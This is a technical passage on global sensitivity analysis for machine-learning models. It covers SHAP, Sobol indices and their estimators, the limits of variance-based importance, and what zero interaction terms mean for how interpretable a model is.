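*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out that Sobol indices are not designed to measure importance at a specific point. A homeowner who wants to know why the model gave a low value for one district needs a different tool, such as the popular SHAP, which applies the Shapley rule to a single prediction.

SHAP divides f(x) minus the mean output among the inputs. The value of a group of inputs is now the amount by which the expected output changes when we learn their values, E[f | X_S = x_S] − E[f]. With independent inputs, the interventional and observational versions of this rule are the same. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the result is an equal division of the functional ANOVA components at the point x:

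SHAP value of i at x = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

With three inputs, the SHAP value of x1 is f_1 + (f_12 + f_13)/2 + f_123/3. In the running example, this gives x1 + x1·x2/2 for x1, x1·x2/2 for x2 and zero for x3. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the SHAP values of x1 and x2 are 1 and −1. They add up to zero, so the prediction equals the mean output, which is also zero, even though both inputs affect it.

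The Möbius formula always splits f(x) into terms, called Harsanyi dividends in game theory, and SHAP divides each term equally among its inputs. Herren and colleagues stress that these terms are functional ANOVA components only if the inputs are independent, and acknowledge that earlier versions of their paper did not make this clear. They also explain why approximate SHAP values can be accurate. The full calculation needs 2^d conditional expectations, but if the model has no interactions above order 2, the sampling scheme in the standard SHAP software divides the components correctly after only 2d subsets of the inputs.

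An input's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its SHAP values and the model's output, divided by the variance of f. Using the variance of the SHAP values instead underestimates the effect of any input involved in an interaction, because it divides each interaction's variance by |S|² rather than |S|. In the running example, the SHAP values of x1 have a variance of 1.25 and those of x2 have a variance of 0.25. Divided by the variance of f, these are 0.625 and 0.125, while the Shapley effects are 0.75 and 0.25.

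*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) recommends looking at local values before averaging them, because an input may matter only in one region of the input space.

### When variance is a poor measure of importance

Because variance is an average, a large effect barely changes it if the effect is rare enough. Consider

f = x1 + 10·1{x3 > 5},

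with independent standard normal inputs, where the last term is 10 when x3 is above 5 and 0 otherwise. A standard normal input exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million cases. The last term therefore has a variance of about 0.00003, compared with 1 for x1. The model has no interactions, so the first-order index, Shapley effect and total index of x3 are all about 0.00003. Yet when x3 does exceed 5, the output rises by 10 of its standard deviations.

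For some purposes 0.00003 is the right answer, since it is the mean squared error of predicting f without knowing x3. But an engineer needs more than the average error if the rare cases are bridge collapses. The number also depends heavily on the input distribution. If x3 had a mean of 5 instead of 0, it would exceed 5 half the time and account for 96% of the variance.

Many researchers reply that other measures suit such questions better. One family uses slopes. The derivative-based measure of input i is the average of (∂f/∂x_i)², the squared slope of f with respect to that input. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes how it gives an upper bound on the total index, which allows cheap screening for unimportant inputs. For a normal input with variance σ_i², the bound is

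T_i ≤ σ_i² · E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] / Var(f).

In the running example, the average squared slopes are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the bounds are 1 and 0.5, which equal the total indices.

But the bound requires a smooth function. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so x3 would get a score of zero in the rare-step example. Models made of decision trees consist entirely of steps, so all their inputs would score zero. If we replace the jump with a ramp 0.0001 wide, the average squared slope for x3 becomes about 1.5, larger than the 1 for x1, but a random sample would almost never include a point on the ramp.

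Density-based measures compare entire distributions of the output. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) defines Borgonovo's index as half the average area between the output's probability density and its density once we know X_i. In the running example, S_2 is zero but this index is above zero for x2, because knowing x2 leaves the average output unchanged but changes its standard deviation to |1 + x2|.

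These measures can also help when the output is skewed. Yang (2023), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, discusses the ratio x1/x2, where x1 and x2 follow chi-squared distributions with 10 and 13.978 degrees of freedom. The two total indices are equal, at about 0.55, but measures that use the whole distribution, including one based on entropy, rank x1 higher. x1 also ranks higher after taking logarithms of the output, because log x1 − log x2 has no interactions and x1 accounts for 59% of its variance. Sobol indices therefore depend on the scale of the output, whereas Borgonovo's index is the same on both scales. However, *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that density-based indices are generally harder to calculate, and Yang used ten million samples to estimate the entropy measure for this two-input function.

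Borgonovo's index does not solve the problem of the rare step. For x3 it is only about 0.0000006, even smaller than the Sobol index, because it averages over the values of x3, and nearly all of them barely change the output's distribution. It also ignores how far the output moves once its density given x3 no longer overlaps its overall density.

Raising deviations to a power higher than 2 puts more weight on extremes, and *Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013) develops measures for this purpose. In the rare-step example, the average fourth power is 0.003 for the x3 term and 3 for x1. At the tenth power, the x3 term has the larger average, about 2,900 compared with 945 for x1.

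A simpler option is to keep Sobol indices but change the output. If we are worried that f might exceed 8, we can analyse a function that equals 1 when f exceeds 8 and 0 otherwise. The first-order index of x3 for this function is about 0.98. But to estimate it, we still have to find the rare cases. In a random sample of 100,000 inputs, there is a 97% chance that x3 never exceeds 5, and the outputs would then look as if x3 had no effect.

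## Estimating Sobol indices from samples

We can average the running example by hand, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees is too complex for that, so we have to estimate its indices from a sample of inputs and outputs. We still assume that the inputs are independent.

The most direct way to estimate S_i is to fix x_i, average f over many draws of the other inputs, repeat this for many values of x_i, and take the variance of the averages. But each average is noisy, and the noise adds to the variance. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, show that averages of n outputs inflate the index by (1 − S_i)/n. For the unused x3 in the running example, averages of 10 outputs would give an index of about 0.1 instead of 0. A larger n reduces this bias but leaves fewer values of x_i for the same number of model runs. Even with the best balance between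 the two, halving the typical error takes eight times as many runs, whereas methods that compare pairs of outputs need only four times as many.

### Swapping one column at a time

Suppose we can run the model on any inputs we choose. We draw two matrices, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input, and fill each column with independent draws from its input's distribution. For each input i, we build a matrix A_B^(i) by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B. We run the model on every row of every matrix and write f(A)_v for the output on row v of A.

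Row v of A_B^(i) takes x_i from row v of B and all other inputs from row v of A. Comparing the model's outputs on A_B^(i) and B shows how similar two outputs are when their inputs share only x_i. Comparing its outputs on A_B^(i) and A shows how much the output changes when only x_i changes. Statisticians call this pick-freeze, because it freezes some inputs and picks new values for the others. The inputs must be independent, since swapping a column could otherwise create combinations that never occur.

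Sobol' based his estimator on the fact that

Var(E[f | X_i]) = Cov(f(B), f(A_B^(i))).

To see why, suppose we know X_i. The two outputs are then independent, and both have mean E[f | X_i], so their product averages E[f | X_i]². Averaging this over X_i and subtracting the squared mean of f gives the variance of E[f | X_i]. The estimator uses sample averages instead:

S_i ≈ [(1/N) Σ f(B)_v · f(A_B^(i))_v − f̄²] / V,

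where f̄ and V are the sample mean and variance of the outputs.

Saltelli's estimator replaces the squared mean with another average of products. The outputs f(A)_v and f(B)_v are independent, so their product also averages the squared mean of f, and

S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)_v · [f(A_B^(i))_v − f(A)_v] / V.

Jansen's estimators use squared differences:

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v]² / V,

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ [f(B)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v]² / V.

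The formulas include a factor of one half because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution averages twice the distribution's variance. In the formula for T_i, the two outputs share every input except x_i, so half their mean squared difference is the variance that remains when we know all the other inputs. In the formula for S_i, they share only x_i, so half their mean squared difference is the variance that remains when we know x_i alone. We divide that by the total variance and subtract the result from 1 to get S_i.

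In the running example, redrawing x2 changes the output by x1·(x2′ − x2), where x2′ is the new value. The square of x1 averages 1 and the square of x2′ − x2 averages 2, so half the mean squared change is 1. Dividing by the variance of f, which is 2, gives T_2 = 0.5, as before. Redrawing x1 changes the output by (1 + x2)·(x1′ − x1). Half the mean squared change is then 2, and dividing by the variance gives T_1 = 1.

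Analysts can mix these formulas because they all use the same model runs. By default, the R package that *sensobol* (2021) describes uses Saltelli's formula for first-order indices and Jansen's for total indices, while *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses Jansen's for both.

The full design takes N runs for A, N for B and N for each swapped matrix, or N(d + 2) in total. With 8 inputs and N = 10,000, that is 100,000 runs. A trained housing model can usually make that many predictions in seconds, but a simulation that takes an hour per run would need more than 11 years. The number of runs also grows with the number of inputs, so with 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs, even a design for first-order indices alone could have only 10 rows.

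To estimate the interaction index S_12, we estimate the closed index of inputs 1 and 2 together and subtract S_1 and S_2, so the result contains the errors of all three estimates. Interactions also take more model runs to estimate, because each closed index needs its own set of N runs. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), estimating the indices of all subsets takes 2^d·N runs, which is 2.56 million for the same 8 inputs and 10,000 rows.

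### Estimates near zero

Swapping the column for x3 in the running example changes no outputs, so every difference in Jansen's formula for T_3 is 0 and the estimate is exactly 0 at any sample size. Saltelli's formula for S_3 also gives exactly 0, because the term in brackets is 0 in every row.

For x3, Sobol's formula averages the products of unrelated outputs, f(A)_v and f(B)_v, and the average is close to zero but almost never exactly zero. With N = 10,000, the estimate of S_3 has a standard error of 0.01 and is negative about half the time, although a true index cannot be negative.

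The noise can be far worse if the output has a large mean. Suppose we add 100 to the output of the running example, which changes none of its indices. Sobol's formula now subtracts two numbers close to 10,000 to find a difference near zero. If we estimate f̄ from the outputs of A alone, the standard error of S_3 rises from 0.01 to about 1, as large as the whole range of the index. To avoid this, we can subtract the estimated mean from every output before applying any of the formulas. Janon and colleagues instead estimate f̄ from both sets of outputs in the product, so that the added constant cancels.

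*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compares eight formulas for the total index in 18,432 simulations. The simulations used randomly generated test functions and varied the number of inputs, the input distributions and the number of model runs. For Jansen's formula, Janon's and two others, the median correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs was about 0.9. The median was about 0.35 for an early formula by Homma and Saltelli and for another total-index formula by Saltelli and colleagues. In some simulations, the average error of these two was above 100, although a total index cannot exceed 1. Both have the weakness described above because they take the squared mean from the outputs of A alone.

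The benchmark may slightly favour Jansen's formula, because Puy and colleagues also used it, with a larger sample, to compute the "true" indices. But Janon's formula did about as well. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) gives a separate reason to prefer Jansen's formula for total indices: its numerator cannot be negative, and it is just as accurate in large samples.

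Small first-order indices are harder to estimate. In the running example, S_2 is 0 even though the model uses x2, so swapping its column changes the outputs. Saltelli's formula then has a standard error of about 0.012 with N = 10,000, which is too large to distinguish an index of 0 from one of 0.01.

Owen proposed a formula for such cases that multiplies two differences in output. The first is the change when we redraw x_i and keep the other inputs fixed. The second also starts from the original x_i, but we give all the other inputs new values before redrawing x_i again. Any constant added to the output cancels within each difference. Zhang and Chen tested this formula on the Ishigami function, on products of three and five one-input functions, and on a rainfall model with five parameters. It was the most accurate for indices below about 0.1, while the ordinary pick-freeze formula was best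 above about 0.4.

This seems to conflict with the benchmark by Puy and colleagues, where a version of Owen's formula came last. But that version estimated the total index T_i as 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs. When T_i is small, that closed index is close to 1, and Owen's formula is inaccurate for large indices.

### Sampling error

With many rows, the estimates are approximately normal around the true index, so we can calculate confidence intervals. *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) proves this for two pick-freeze estimators. For example, Jansen's estimate of T_2 in the running example has a standard error of about 0.014 when N = 10,000, so a 95% interval would typically run from about 0.47 to 0.53. Halving its width would take 40,000 rows.

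Comparing two inputs requires the joint distribution of their estimated indices, not just a separate interval for each, because the estimates share model runs and so have correlated errors. *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) derives this joint distribution for several indices, which lets us test whether one input has a larger index than another. Sampling error can also put an input's estimated total index below its estimated first-order index, although the true total index is never smaller. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes this problem with the usual estimates. It is most likely when an input has no interactions, because its two true indices are then equal.

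These intervals can fail when a large effect is rare. In the earlier example with a step at x3 = 5, nearly every design with N = 10,000 would miss the step, and Jansen's estimate of T_3 would then be exactly 0 with a standard error of 0.

We can often reduce the error without more runs by spreading the points more evenly. Random points leave gaps and clusters, whereas quasi-random sequences, such as Sobol's, place each new point where earlier ones are sparse. In the benchmark by Puy and colleagues, seven of the eight formulas came closer to the true indices with quasi-random points. Quasi-random points are not independent, though, so the usual formula for the standard error does not apply. A common way to estimate the error is to repeat the calculation with several randomly scrambled versions of the sequence and measure how much the results vary.

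*Adaptive Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods for Cubature* (2017) presents a method that keeps adding quasi-random points until its error bound is below a chosen tolerance. The method met a tolerance of 0.005 for every first-order index of a test function with six inputs. Putting the same estimated averages directly into the index formula sometimes missed this tolerance, because the index is a ratio and errors in its numerator and denominator do not necessarily cancel.

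Latin hypercube sampling, another way to spread the points, divides each input's range into N equally likely slices and draws one value from each. Zhang and Chen found that it improved the pick-freeze formulas only modestly. For first-order indices, it gave a much larger improvement to the direct method of averaging at fixed values of x_i. But two methods that correct the direct method's bias with a fixed number of draws per value failed under Latin hypercube sampling. Their corrections assume that the values of x_i are drawn independently, which Latin hypercube values are not, so their errors stopped shrinking as the number of runs grew.

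### Estimating from a fixed table

Sometimes we have only a table of inputs and outputs and cannot run the model again. The table probably has no two rows with exactly the same x_i, so we cannot form pick-freeze pairs. But it does have rows with almost the same x_i, which the rank estimator uses instead.

The idea comes from a correlation coefficient by the statistician Sourav Chatterjee. We sort the rows by x and replace each output with its rank, r, from smallest to largest. The coefficient is

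1 − 3·Σ |r_(j+1) − r_j| / (n² − 1),

where the sum runs over neighbouring rows. If the output is a smooth function of x, neighbours have similar ranks and the coefficient is near 1. If the output is unrelated to x, the coefficient is near 0. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, adapted this idea to Sobol indices by multiplying the outputs of neighbouring rows instead of comparing their ranks:

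S_i ≈ [(1/N) Σ y_v · y_next(v) − ȳ²] / V,

where y_v is the output in row v and next(v) is the row with the next larger value of x_i. The row with the largest value is followed by the one with the smallest.

When rows are sorted by x_i, neighbouring rows have nearly the same x_i but unrelated values of the other inputs, so they are almost a pick-freeze pair. If we sort the running example by x1, neighbouring outputs are about x1·(1 + x2) and x1·(1 + x2′). Their product averages 1, and dividing by the variance of 2 gives S_1 = 0.5. If we sort by x3, neighbouring outputs are unrelated and their product averages 0, though not exactly 0 in a finite sample. With 20,640 rows, as in the housing data, the standard error of the S_3 estimate would be about 0.007.

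One table is enough for all the first-order indices, because we only need to sort it again for each input. The revised paper, Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compares the two methods on a product of six one-input functions, using the same total number of runs for each. The errors below are for the first input, whose true index is about 0.46, and are the square roots of the published mean squared errors:

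| Total model runs | Typical error, pick-freeze | Typical error, rank estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 350 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The rank estimator was about three times as accurate as pick-freeze, which would need about nine times as many runs to match it. Neither method could reliably measure the smallest index, that of the sixth input. Its true value is about 0.04, and the rank estimator's typical error with 700 runs was also about 0.04. The comparison covers only first-order indices. With one more set of runs, a pick-freeze design can also estimate every total index, which the rank estimator cannot do.

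The first proof that the rank estimator's errors are approximately normal required f to be twice differentiable in x_i, which excludes tree models because their outputs jump. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini, 2026) removes this requirement, assuming only that the output is bounded and that x_i has a continuous distribution, so that no two rows tie. It also calculates the estimator's bias. The estimate is slightly too low because neighbours differ in x_i, and the shortfall is half the mean squared difference in E[f | X_i] between neighbours, divided by Var(f). For a function with a fixed number of jumps, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, much faster than the random error, so the usual confidence interval still works for trees.

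We can use more of the table by pairing each row with several neighbours. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (2023) shows that with k neighbours, the variance exceeds the theoretical minimum by an amount proportional to 1/k.

For a group of inputs there is no single order to sort by, so we look for the rows that are closest in all of those inputs at once. In *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, Anirban Chatterjee (not the inventor of the coefficient), Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) multiply each row's output by the outputs of its K nearest neighbours, average these products, and subtract the average product over all pairs of rows. The computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows. Their test of whether the index is zero compares the standardized estimate with a normal distribution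 and needs no resampling. The test cannot reveal that the running example uses x2, because S_2 is 0.

Total indices are the hardest to estimate from a table. For T_i, we need rows that agree on every input except i, and *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) describes an estimator that uses the nearest available rows. With eight inputs, we have to match seven. If those seven are uniform and the table has 20,640 rows, a cube that contains one row on average has sides about a quarter as long as each input's range. The nearest rows therefore differ quite a lot in the inputs we want to match, so their outputs differ even if f does not use x_i. For the unused x3 in the running example, this estimate would be above 0, whereas Jansen's is exactly 0. According to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023), the error of such estimates no longer shrinks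 at the usual rate of 1/√N once there are five or more inputs.

The estimates also depend on whether the table contains the model's outputs or real outcomes. If we apply the rank estimator to actual house prices, the numerator describes the true regression function m instead of f, and the noise in the prices increases the total variance, which makes every first-order index smaller. A nearest-neighbour estimate of a total index would include the noise in the effect of x_i, because two houses with identical inputs can still sell for different prices.

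### Thousands of inputs

An older method for tables groups the rows into bins by their value of x_i and calculates the variance of the output within each bin. It then averages these variances, weighting each by the number of rows in its bin, divides the average by the total variance, and subtracts the result from 1 to estimate S_i. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, extended the method to models with more than 100,000 inputs. Their version processes the table in batches, because the whole table may not fit in memory.

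The choice of bins can cause errors that more data do not remove. Portone and colleagues tested a polynomial containing an x2² term, using normally distributed inputs and 50 bins. When every bin held the same number of rows, the outermost bins were wide, and x2² varied a lot within them. The method counted this variation as unexplained, so the estimate of S_2 was clearly too low even with 100,000 rows. Equal-width bins reduced the error because few rows fell in the outer ones.

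With many inputs, small errors also add up. In a test function with 1,000 inputs, the true first-order indices sum to 0.35. When Portone and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 rows and dropped the negative estimates, the rest summed to 4.37, although the true indices cannot sum to more than 1. The sum was 0.68 with 10,000 rows and 0.36 with 100,000.

Their remedy uses the negative estimates to measure the noise. Since no true index is negative, these estimates show how far the estimate of a near-zero index can stray. The method mirrors the negative estimates around zero, calculates the standard deviation, and keeps only indices larger than four times that number. In the test function, the indices it kept summed to 0.18 with 1,000 rows and 0.29 with 100,000, so the cut-off also removes some small but real indices.

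They applied this to a neural network that detects bright spots in simulated satellite images. The network was designed for analog hardware, which stores each of its 10,696 weights with a small random error. The inputs were the stored weights, and the output was the average predicted brightness of a spot. The researchers could not set the errors, so they could not use pick-freeze. From 50,000 samples, they found 209 weights above the cut-off, and the ten largest indices summed to 0.52. Some noise remained. With a cut-off of three standard deviations instead of four, the indices summed to 1.14, although their true sum cannot exceed 1. For a larger network with 174,128 weights, 1,205 indices passed the cut-off and summed to only 0.28, probably because interactions account for much of the variance.

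### Reading indices from an expansion

We can calculate Sobol indices without comparing outputs if we can write f as a weighted sum of orthonormal functions. Apart from one constant function, these have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.

For each input, we choose a family of functions that is orthonormal under that input's distribution. For a standard normal input, the family starts with x and (x² − 1)/√2 and continues with polynomials of higher degree. For an input that is uniform between −π and π, we can use √2·sin(kx) and √2·cos(kx) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in a Fourier series. Multiplying functions of different inputs gives functions of several inputs, which are also orthonormal because the inputs are independent. The model is then

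f(x) = c_0 + Σ c_k·φ_k(x),

where each φ_k is one of these functions or products. Engineers call this a polynomial chaos expansion when the functions are polynomials.

The component f_S is the sum of the terms whose φ_k uses exactly the inputs in S. Each term has variance c_k², so

S_S = (sum of c_k² over the terms that use exactly S) / (sum of c_k² over all terms except the constant).

The running example is in this form. x1 and x1·x2 are orthonormal functions, each with a coefficient of 1, so S_1 and S_12 are both 1/2. In the Ishigami function, 7·sin²(x2) equals 3.5 − 3.5·cos(2·x2), so the main effect of x2 is a single cosine term. The coefficient of the normalized function √2·cos(2·x2) is −3.5/√2, whose square is 6.125. Dividing by the total variance of 13.84 gives 0.442, the same as before.

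For a trained model, we have to estimate the coefficients. Each c_k is the average of f(X)·φ_k(X), so we can estimate it by averaging over a sample. Alternatively, we can fit all the coefficients at once by regression. Either way, one set of model outputs gives every index, including those for interactions.

But there may be many coefficients, such as 1,287 for polynomials of degree up to 5 in eight inputs. If we estimate each coefficient by averaging, noise makes the ones that should be zero slightly positive or negative, and squaring them makes these errors all positive. With 10,000 samples, each one adds roughly 1/10,000 of the variance, so about 1,300 of them could inflate the total by 13%. Methods that keep only a few non-zero terms reduce this problem.

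Leaving out terms causes a different error, especially for tree models. Consider a function that is −1 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, with x uniform between −1 and 1. Polynomials of degree up to 5 capture only 90% of its variance. If a model is the sum of several such steps and smooth effects of other inputs, a polynomial expansion will understate the indices of the inputs with steps.

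### Replacing the model with a faster one

When each run of a model is slow, engineers often fit a faster model, called a surrogate, to a few hundred runs and estimate the indices from that. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) separates the resulting error into sampling error and surrogate error. Running the surrogate more times reduces only the sampling error. If we know a limit on how far the surrogate's output can be from the original model's, the paper's method gives a confidence interval that accounts for both errors.

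*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) bounds the surrogate error in proportion to the unexplained share of the standard deviation, not the variance. A surrogate that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained leaves 10% of the standard deviation unexplained. Suppose the true first-order index of an input is 0.25, so the standard deviation of E[f | X_i] is 0.5 times that of f. The surrogate could change this factor by up to 0.1, to between 0.4 and 0.6. Squaring gives an index between 0.16 and 0.36, as a share of the original model's variance. This is the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

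However, a surrogate can be inaccurate even if its Sobol indices are similar to those of the model it approximates. For example, x1 + x1·x2 and x1 − x1·x2 have identical Sobol indices, but using one to predict the other gives a mean squared error of 4, twice the variance of either function.

A trained model usually runs fast enough to need no surrogate. But the model is itself a surrogate for the true regression function m. If we use its indices to describe m, the same bound applies, although we cannot directly measure the distance between the model and m.

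## What a zero term tells the reader of a model

In the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2 with independent inputs, x2 and x3 both have a first-order index of zero, but f depends on x2 and not on x3. The meaning of a zero therefore depends on which index is zero. The results below assume independent inputs and an output with finite, nonzero variance.

### Zero total, superset and first-order indices

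The total index T_i is zero exactly when f does not vary with x_i, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. This follows from the definition of T_i as the average of Var(f | all inputs except i), divided by Var(f). Because a variance is never negative, its average is zero only if the variance is zero for almost all values of the other inputs, meaning all but a set with probability zero. With the other inputs fixed at any of those values, f is the same for almost all x_i. Conversely, if f does not vary with x_i, fixing the other inputs fixes f, so the variance is zero.

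Independence matters because X_i must keep its whole range after we fix the other inputs. If X2 were an exact copy of X1, fixing X2 would also fix X1, and T_1 would be zero even for f = x1.

The exception for probability zero is usually harmless. Suppose a model uses x3 only to add 1 to its output when x3 is exactly 0.5. If x3 is standard normal, this happens with probability zero, so T_3 is zero. But if we round x3 to one decimal place, 0.5 has positive probability and T_3 is no longer zero.

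For a pair of inputs, we need the superset index, which is the sum of the Sobol indices of all sets that contain both. It is zero exactly when

f = g + h,

where g is a function that does not involve x_i and h is a function that does not involve x_j (again ignoring sets of probability zero). One direction follows from the decomposition. If the superset index is zero, every component that contains both inputs is zero. We can put all the components without x_i into g. The rest contain x_i, so they cannot contain x_j, and we put them into h.

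For the other direction, we move x_i to a new value x_i′ and see how much f changes, then repeat this with x_j at a new value x_j′, and subtract the first change from the second. The result is

Δ = f(x_i′, x_j′) − f(x_i, x_j′) − f(x_i′, x_j) + f(x_i, x_j),

with all other inputs fixed. Any function that lacks x_i or x_j cancels out of Δ, so Δ is zero if f = g + h. A component that contains both inputs appears four times, and the four values are uncorrelated if we draw x_i′ and x_j′ independently. The average of Δ² is therefore four times the summed variance of these components, so

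superset index of i and j = E[Δ²] / (4·Var(f)).

If Δ is always zero, so is the index. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) also writes the superset index as the mean square of such a contrast. In the running example, Δ for x1 and x2 is (x1′ − x1)·(x2′ − x2). Its square averages 2 × 2 = 4, and dividing by 4 × 2 gives the correct index, 0.5.

If house age and median income have a superset index of zero, adding ten years to house age changes the predicted price by the same amount in rich and poor districts that are otherwise identical. The change can still depend on other inputs, such as latitude, but a reader can study the effect of age without considering income. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* that inputs that do interact must be interpreted together. *META-ANOVA* (2024) extends the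 definition of no interaction to larger groups. Under this definition, k inputs have no joint interaction if f is a sum of k functions, each of which omits a different one of those inputs.

Two inputs x_i and x_j can interact even when S_ij is zero. With independent standard normal inputs, f = x1·x2·x3 has S_12 = 0, because the product averages to zero over x3. But the effect of x1 depends on x2 whenever x3 is not zero, and the superset index of x1 and x2 is 1.

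A zero main effect shows even less, as x2 in the running example illustrates. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a less obvious case,

f = x1² + log|x2|·sin(πx3/2),

with inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1. The sine averages zero over x3, so x2 has no main effect, and a fitted model made only of one-input curves drew an almost flat curve for it. The total index of x2 is about 0.46.

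### How many terms a reader has to check

Zeros help a reader because the number of possible terms doubles with every extra input. The counts below include the constant.

| Inputs | All terms | Up to order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 37 | 93 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 34 | about 17 billion | 35 | 596 | 6,580 |

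If we keep only terms up to a fixed order K, the number of terms grows roughly like d^K instead of 2^d. Potts and Schmischke prove in *Approximation of High-Dimensional Periodic Functions with Fourier-Based Methods* that this number is below (e·d/K)^K, where e ≈ 2.718.

Order two is a natural place to stop because we can plot every term up to that order. A main effect is a curve, and a pair term is a heat map, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes. A term of order three would need a separate heat map for each value of the third input.

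If every term above order two is zero, the drawings show the whole model. A reader can compute a prediction by reading one value from each drawing and adding these values to the constant. The running example needs only a straight line for x1 and a heat map for x1·x2. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, these give 2 and −2, so the prediction is 0.

The drawings also make a model easier to correct. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, describe an earlier model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, which contradicts medical evidence. A doctor who sees such a curve can delete it. If asthma has no interactions, the model then ignores asthma. Otherwise, asthma still affects the prediction through its interaction terms, which are drawn as heat maps.

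### When the missing terms are small but not zero

Terms above order two are rarely all zero in a trained model. Suppose we keep the constant and some collection of other terms, and drop the rest. The error is the sum of the dropped terms, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances. Dividing by the variance of f gives

unexplained share of variance = sum of the Sobol indices of the dropped terms.

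In the example with log|x2|, the two nonzero main effects have indices of about 0.08 and 0.46, so a sum of one-input curves, which leaves out the interaction, can explain at most about 54% of the variance. The fitted model of this kind explained 53%, and a model that could also use pair terms explained 97%.

We can calculate the share of variance lost by subtracting the sum of the indices we keep from 1, without estimating each dropped term. The loss can be large even if every dropped term is tiny. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,365 terms above order two, and if each had an index of only 0.0000005, together they would account for more than half the variance.

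Dropping terms that hold a small share of the variance can still cause large errors. If a model's predicted house prices have a standard deviation of $100,000 and the dropped terms hold 5% of the variance, the typical error is the square root of 0.05 times $100,000, or about $22,000. The error is also spread unevenly. Dropping the rare step at x3 = 5 from the earlier example would change almost no predictions, but would make the few above the step badly wrong.

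The effective dimension is a measure of how high an order of terms we need. Potts and Schmischke use a version called the superposition dimension, which is the lowest order such that the terms up to it account for at least a chosen share of the variance, such as 99%. For the Ishigami function, the main effects account for 76% of the variance and the pair terms for the rest, so the superposition dimension is 1 for a 75% share and 2 for a 99% share.

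Statisticians who design experiments have long relied on the sparsity-of-effects principle, that main effects and low-order interactions usually drive most of the response. This is an observation about typical problems, not a theorem, though some theory supports it. Potts and Schmischke prove that high-order terms must be small for certain smooth periodic functions, with tighter limits for smoother functions. Predictions from tree models change in jumps, so results of this kind apply less to them.

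Ferrere and colleagues tested the idea on models trained on six public datasets. They approximated each model with main effects and pair terms, or with main effects alone. The approximation explained at least 85% of the variance in the model's output in every case. For California housing, main effects and pair terms explained 86% of the variance for an xgboost model, and main effects alone explained 88% for a neural network. For a superconductor dataset with 81 inputs, main effects alone explained 86% for the xgboost model and 89% for the neural network.

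The inputs in these datasets are dependent, so the shares are not sums of ordinary Sobol indices. The shares probably also understate how much low-order terms can explain. Ferrere and colleagues ran the same procedure on an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is normally a sum of one-input curves and two-input heat maps, so terms up to order two should explain all of it. On the housing data, the procedure recovered only 89%. At least some of the gap must come from the estimation method, which uses polynomials of limited degree.

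The principle can also fail badly. Take f = (1 + x1)·(1 + x2)·…·(1 + x10), with independent standard normal inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1,024 terms, one for each set of inputs, and all except the constant have variance 1. The terms of order one and two together hold only 5% of the variance, and explaining 90% takes terms up to order seven. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) notes that, with d inputs, each input appears in one term of an additive function but in 2^(d−1) terms of a multiplicative one. The product is still easy to understand from its formula, so a function can be simple without having few non-zero terms.

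### The argument that few terms make a model interpretable

Many researchers build models with few terms because they expect people to understand them. Their argument has roughly these steps:

- All terms of f are zero, or negligible, except a modest number of order one or two.
- We can draw each of the remaining terms, and the drawings add up to f, so they hide nothing about the model.
- A person can read the drawings and combine them.
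- So a person who has the drawings can understand the model.

The argument is valid, but the first and third steps are often doubtful. People also tend to draw a conclusion about the world that the argument does not support.

### Whether the other terms are really zero

A term can be nonzero even when its estimate is below a threshold. Suppose we redraw x_i in 10,000 random rows and the output never changes, so the estimate of T_i is exactly zero. We can then be 95% confident that the probability of a random redraw changing the output is below about 0.0003. To bound T_i, we also need a limit on the size of the change. If no redraw can change the output by more than 10 standard deviations, T_i is at most 0.0003 × 10² / 2 = 0.015.

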